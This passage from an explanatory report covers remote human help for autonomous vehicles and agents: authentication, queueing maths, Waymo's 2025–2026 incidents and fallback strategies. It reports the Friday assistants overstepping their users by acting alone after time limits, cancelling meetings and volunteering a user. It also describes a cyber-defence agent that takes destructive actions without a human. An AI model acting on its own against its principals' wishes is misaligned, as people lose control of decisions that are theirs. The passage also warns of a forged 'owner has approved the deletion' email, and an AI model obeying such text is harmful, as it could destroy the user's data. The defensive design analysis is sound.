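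A confirmation step can catch mistakes such as pressing the wrong button. When an operator selects "Reroute" in Tener and Lanir's prototype, the screen offers "Confirm" and "Cancel" before the car acts. Vehicle 7 could likewise show the manager its path across the footpath and wait for a second press. This would not help a manager who has misjudged the scene.

The companies' letters don't say how often cars rejected advice, how often they were right to do so, or how often they followed bad advice. Waymo tests every software release to check that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The test would be more informative if it also included wrong answers to factual questions, such as whether a bus is loading children, and if Waymo published the share of wrong answers that the cars caught.

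### Who is answering

Someone without authority could send the vehicle a plausible answer, so companies check who is connecting. Helpers at Waymo and Tesla log in with a physical security device as well as a password or other proof. Waymo and May Mobility use mutual authentication, in which the vehicle and the control centre each prove their identity to the other. Without this check, someone could pose as the centre and send commands, or pose as a vehicle and ask for sensitive information.

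Each answer also has to be tied to a specific request. May Mobility's system blocks expired and unauthorized commands. In the yard, the manager's "Yes" should include Vehicle 7's request number, so that nobody can record it and reuse it when the footpath is full of people. The vehicle also has to check that the manager is allowed to grant this permission, since a valid login only proves who someone is.

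The log should link the answer to a named person. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool, and it links the session to that specialist's account. May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log and records their screens, but it does not keep the streamed raw data after the session. Screen recordings may be enough to show what an agent saw if they are sharp enough to reveal a small light or sign.

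A passer-by has no account to log in to. A yard worker could hold a staff badge against a reader on the vehicle, but the vehicle should limit what anyone else's answer can make it do. Someone could also cover the telephone number on the sticker with a different one, so the operator should list the number on its website, where a helper can check it before moving an expensive machine on instructions from a stranger on the phone.

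For software agents, the most important precaution is to keep replies to their requests for help separate from everything else they read. A coding agent deciding whether to delete a database may open an email containing the sentence "The owner has approved the deletion", which anyone could have written. The approval should arrive through a channel that only the owner's account can use, and the program that deletes the database should check for it there, without relying on the language model's reading of the conversation.

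## How many helpers are needed and what to do when none answers

The safety manager can answer Vehicle 7 within three minutes only if too many other vehicles aren't waiting for the same person. Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of systems one person can serve the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a system works acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a helper needs to deal with it:

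fan-out ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a yard vehicle runs for 200 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds. One person can then serve 401 vehicles, 400 that are running and one that is being helped. Ten people can serve about 4,000.

Interaction time includes the time a helper needs to understand the scene. In the field trials described earlier, this took about 162 seconds when a stuck vehicle could not identify why it was stuck. If each request takes that long instead of 30 seconds, the fan-out (the number of vehicles one helper can support) falls from 401 to 75. Better messages can therefore reduce the number of helpers needed more than faster controls can.

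The formula assumes that a helper is busy every second and that vehicles ask for help one at a time. Real vehicles sometimes ask at the same time, so a centre needs spare capacity.

### A queue that clears and a queue that grows

Suppose ten helpers serve 3,000 of these vehicles. The vehicles send about 15 requests a minute, and each takes 30 seconds, so the work keeps 7.5 helpers busy on average. The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to staff call centres, gives the chance that a new request has to wait. With c helpers and an average of a helpers' worth of work:

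chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

mean wait = chance of waiting × time per request / (c − a)

For c = 10 and a = 7.5, about 31% of requests wait, and the mean wait over all requests is 3.7 seconds, which would have little effect on most vehicles.

If requests rise to 45 a minute, ten helpers can still finish only 20, so the queue grows by 25 every minute. After ten minutes, 250 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits about 12.5 minutes. When requests return to 15 a minute, the queue shrinks by only five a minute, so it takes another 50 minutes to clear.

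With 25 helpers, the mean wait during the surge would be about six seconds, but in ordinary hours those helpers would be idle 70% of the time. A company that staffs for the average day saves on wages but risks a long queue during a surge.

The company cannot use Erlang C to estimate that risk, because the formula assumes that requests arrive independently. Under that assumption, a minute with 45 or more requests would come about once in 6,000 years. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can cause much of a fleet to send the same question at once. The same event may also cut the connection to the helpers.

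### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion.

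The company at first declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave totals and a timeline. The city answered in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor's text messages to the company. Together they give this sequence:

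| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. Waymo notices no particular problems for several hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power. |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
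| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of incident reports. |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear. |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it manually. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars stopped in ordinary traffic jams.

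The city's count is much smaller. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. The figures of 42 and 63 may be compatible, since a quarter of the city's incidents involved more than one car.

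At the same hearing, Waymo said that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Seventy people could easily have handled the day's total workload. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a confirmation lasting 30 seconds (an invented figure), each agent would have had 50 minutes of work.

The requests came too close together for this average to be very useful. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time, according to Cyprus Mail, or about 36 per agent. By the fan-out formula, an agent who spends 30 seconds on each request can serve that many cars only if each asks no more than once every 17.5 minutes. If the 829 cars in the dark area had each asked every five minutes, one agent could have served only 11 of them. Those cars alone would have needed about 75 agents, leaving none for the other cities.

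Waymo says its cars ordinarily resolve most of their questions before a person replies. If a car then withdraws its request, nobody has to deal with it. In the invented control centre, withdrawing half of the 45 requests a minute would slow the queue's growth from 25 a minute to 2.5. But Waymo also says that at dark signals its cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request, so withdrawals could not reduce what had become the most common type of request.

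A second queue formed at the company's telephone hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. When an event stops many cars, many people will want to report them, so the hotline needs its own reserve of staff with the authority and tools to move a car.

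### Backlog or lost coverage

Waymo blames the number of requests, but CBS News blames a 5G network failure that made the cars lose contact with their base. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks.

Waymo's account must be at least partly right, because requests have to reach a control centre before they can pile up there. Still, some cars may have lost their connection while others waited in the queue, and the published totals don't separate the two groups. The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Sunset at about 5 p.m. could have made dark junctions harder to judge, but the backup batteries at some phone masts may also have been running out by then.

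More agents can shorten a queue but can't help a car without a signal. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such backup would help with a backlog or a failure at the control centre, but a car that has lost its connection has to find a safe place to stop without advice. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and he blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

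Location data might show which explanation is right. If the longest stops clustered where the phone network had failed, lost coverage would be the more likely cause. SFMTA has asked for the location and duration of each stop, but Waymo treats its detailed reports to the commission as confidential, and the city cannot see them.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, which should let the company react before the queue becomes long. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer questions.

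### The jams and floods of 2026

Later incidents in San Francisco looked similar, but the evidence that remote help played a part varies. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck near the Presidio after a fireworks show. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) adds that many people lost phone service and some cars ran out of power. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time. A shortage of assistants could cause such a jam, but neither Koopman nor Waymo established that these cars were waiting for an answer.

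Some stuck robotaxis may never have asked for help. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis behind a disabled Waymo car, while human drivers gradually realized they had to overtake. If the software in the second car classified the first as ordinary traffic, nothing would have prompted it to send a help request.

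Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had noticed the same pattern in pictures of the December power cut, where some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car's request goes to a different agent. For example, telling the fifth car in a line to drive on doesn't help while the first is still stopped. The control centre should therefore detect that the requests come from one place and assign the whole jam to one person.

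At least five Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco during the floods of 18 November 2026. In Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), a passenger in one of them said that the company's remote operators moved the car into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. Five cars are unlikely to overwhelm 70 agents, so the delay may have come from the difficulty of the problem rather than a queue.

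In a similar case in Atlanta in May, a journalist's robotaxi got stuck in water three times on one trip, and she said an agent had to reverse it out twice (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). These accounts don't contradict Waymo's claim that its agents only give advice, because passengers cannot tell whether an agent is steering or has suggested a path that the car follows.

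Other companies' fleets can also stop together. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April, but does not give the cause.

### Ask someone else, buy time or act

A vehicle that gets no answer has options besides waiting forever and acting alone. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) propose that a system plan a sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Some steps hand the decision to a person or back to the machine. Others buy time by changing the arrangements with everyone affected, for example by postponing a meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means that the system asks a human, waits up to five minutes and then decides by itself, while D stands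 for a step that buys time.

The idea came from mistakes in their own office. Each researcher in the group had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. This caused new problems:

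- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit had expired.

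The time limit made Friday act but did not improve its decisions. The third assistant followed its rule correctly each time, but one long postponement would have annoyed people far less than 50 short ones.

Scerri and colleagues therefore compare whole strategies by their expected utility, the average value of the result minus the cost of waiting for it. For a system that asks a helper and acts alone at time T, the formula is, in slightly simplified notation:

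EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_helper(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_system(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is how likely the helper is to answer at time t. Q is the expected quality of a decision, allowing for the chance of an error and the harm it would do, and W(t) is the harm done by waiting until t. The integral covers the cases where the helper answers in time, and the second part covers the rest.

Buying time changes W. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes when it is due to start, the next minute of waiting costs only as much as a minute did a quarter of an hour earlier, when nobody was in the room yet. In general, if the system buys an amount of time D at time Δ, the cost of waiting until t becomes:

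W(Δ) + [W(t − D) − W(Δ − D)] + cost of the change

This example with invented numbers shows how much the order of the steps matters. The yard vehicle has to decide what to do about the box. The expected loss from errors is 10 units if the vehicle acts alone, 4 if a shift leader decides and 2 if the manager decides. Blocking the lane while waiting adds 3 units of loss a minute. The manager answers after one minute in 60% of cases and after 30 minutes in the rest. The shift leader answers within a minute in 80% of cases. The vehicle can also back into a loading bay, which adds 1 unit but reduces the loss from waiting to 0.1 units a minute. The table leaves out the helpers' time to keep the sums short.

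| Strategy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 10 | 10 |
| Ask the manager and wait | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 92 | 39.8 |
| Ask, wait a minute, act alone | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 13 | 8.2 |
| Ask, wait a minute, ask the shift leader, wait a minute, act alone | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16) | 7.5 |
| Ask, wait a minute, back into the bay, keep waiting | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8.9 | 6.6 |
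| Back into the bay, then ask and wait | 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.4 × 6 | 4.3 |

Waiting without a time limit is by far the worst choice, even though the manager makes the best decisions. The best strategy is to clear the lane before asking, because a vehicle that first considers this after a minute has already spent that minute in the lane.

The time limit follows from the same numbers. While the vehicle blocks the lane, an answer from the manager reduces the loss by 8 units compared with acting alone, and each further minute of waiting adds 3. Waiting another minute is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an answer in that minute is above 3/8, or 37.5%. After the first minute, the manager is unlikely to answer soon, so the vehicle should stop waiting.

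These probabilities describe an ordinary day. If a power cut lowers the manager's chance of answering within a minute from 60% to 5%, asking and waiting a minute has an expected loss of 12.6, which is worse than acting alone. The vehicle cannot detect this drop from its own experience, but the control centre can, so the centre should reply to each request immediately with the expected wait. If that wait is 12.5 minutes, the vehicle can start its fallback at once.

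A later version of Friday chose its strategies with a planning method that accounts for such uncertainty. The group used it around the clock for several months, and it made thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, although they were assessing their own system in their own office. Users could also forbid certain actions. A manager could use such a rule to prevent a vehicle from crossing the footpath without permission, whatever the result of the calculation.

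### What to do when no answer comes

The last step of any strategy is a fallback that needs no helper. Four kinds are common, and none is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody needs the space | The vehicle blocks an ambulance or stands in rising water |
| Retreat | The way back is clear | The roads are already jammed |
| Continue cautiously | The system can detect the danger itself | The danger is one its sensors miss |
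| Decide locally after a time limit | Waiting would do more harm than a likely mistake | The decision requires permission nobody has given |

Vehicles usually stop when no helper answers, and behind the box in the yard this does little harm. In San Francisco, stopping has done more. Besides the late ambulance, SFMTA reports that a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and that stopped cars got in the way of public transport in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. During the November flood, a stopped car on Oak Street took up one of the few lanes still passable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). After an earthquake, stopped cars could block evacuation routes.

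A vehicle should therefore choose where to stop before it asks. It can send its question while approaching a dark junction and pull over before the junction if no answer comes. Its map should mark the places where it must not wait, such as railway crossings, fire station exits and, in the yard, the main gate. When helpers are scarce, they should first answer the vehicles that are doing the most harm where they stand, regardless of when their requests arrived.

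People nearby also need a way to move a vehicle that has stopped in a bad place. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls to the firefighters. Each step takes them away from the emergency, and the second step fails if nobody at the company answers.

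Suspending service works best before anyone is stuck. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of heavy rain. Five days earlier, it had stopped only after 11 a.m., when streets were already under water. In the power cut, most reports of blocked streets came after Waymo had suspended service, probably because hundreds of cars still had to return through the jam. If a storm turns out to be mild, the company loses a day's fares by suspending early, but it bears that loss itself, whereas much of the disruption from a late suspension falls on other road users.

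Riggs prefers to let cars proceed without confirmation, which he told Mass Transit could have resolved the jams. This is plausible for dark signals, which Waymo's cars already recognize in most situations and can cross. It is a poor general rule because a car may fail to recognize a hazard such as standing water, and driving more slowly doesn't then make it safe. The journalist's car in Atlanta drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and that same month Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because their software might let them slow down and then enter standing water.

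Some systems cannot safely stop and wait for help. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that defends the computers on a military vehicle or drone against hostile software. A remote control centre, run by people or by another program, can observe and direct it when there is a connection. Often there is none, because the enemy is jamming the radio or the vehicle has to keep silent to avoid detection. If the defending program waited for an answer, the hostile software would continue its attack.

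The agent therefore has to plan and carry out most or all of its actions alone. It may delete or quarantine software, which could disable the computer it is supposed to protect. Kott and colleagues accept this risk because the enemy might otherwise cause death or destruction. They limit it by allowing destructive actions only on the agent's own computer and only under rules of engagement that people set beforehand. A designer could add a time limit. The agent would ask the control centre for help if it can reach it, wait only as long as the attack allows, and, if no answer comes, choose among the actions the rules permit.

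The time limit only determines when the agent may act on permission its rules already give. Vehicle 7's rules give no such permission for the footpath, so it has to stay behind the box however long the manager takes.

### One answer for many vehicles

A fleet can also reduce the number of questions. Waymo's blackout marking, for example, replaces hundreds of separate confirmations with one piece of information about a region. Suppose that 30 of the 45 requests a minute in the invented centre concern dark signals and that marking the region prevents nine out of ten of them. The remaining 18 requests a minute are within the helpers' capacity of 20, so the mean wait settles at about 20 seconds instead of growing until the power returns.

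The same method works on a smaller scale. If six vehicles ask about the same fallen tree, the software can group their requests and show them to one helper. The vehicles can then store the helper's answer with a location and an expiry time, so that a seventh vehicle doesn't ask again. In the yard, every vehicle can use the manager's confirmation that the box is empty until someone moves or fills it.

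Whether an answer can be reused depends on how quickly it goes out of date. "The power is out in this district" may hold for hours, but "the junction is clear" holds for only a second or two, so each car still has to check the junction for itself. Permission is harder to share than information. If the manager allows Vehicle 7 to use the footpath before 1:58 p.m., Vehicle 8 cannot use that permission, because the manager may have agreed to only one vehicle.

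Reusing an answer also spreads any mistake in it. If a helper is wrong 2% of the time and 50 cars each ask separately, on average one car gets a wrong answer. If all 50 share one answer, the average is the same, but 2% of the time all 50 get it wrong together. Before sharing an answer widely, the centre should ask a second helper. If the two make independent mistakes, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time, and the centre needs two answers instead of 50. The centre should also be able to withdraw a shared answer at once, and cars that have lost their connection should stop using it after a set time. Otherwise, a car still using a blackout report after the power returns could treat a working red light as broken.
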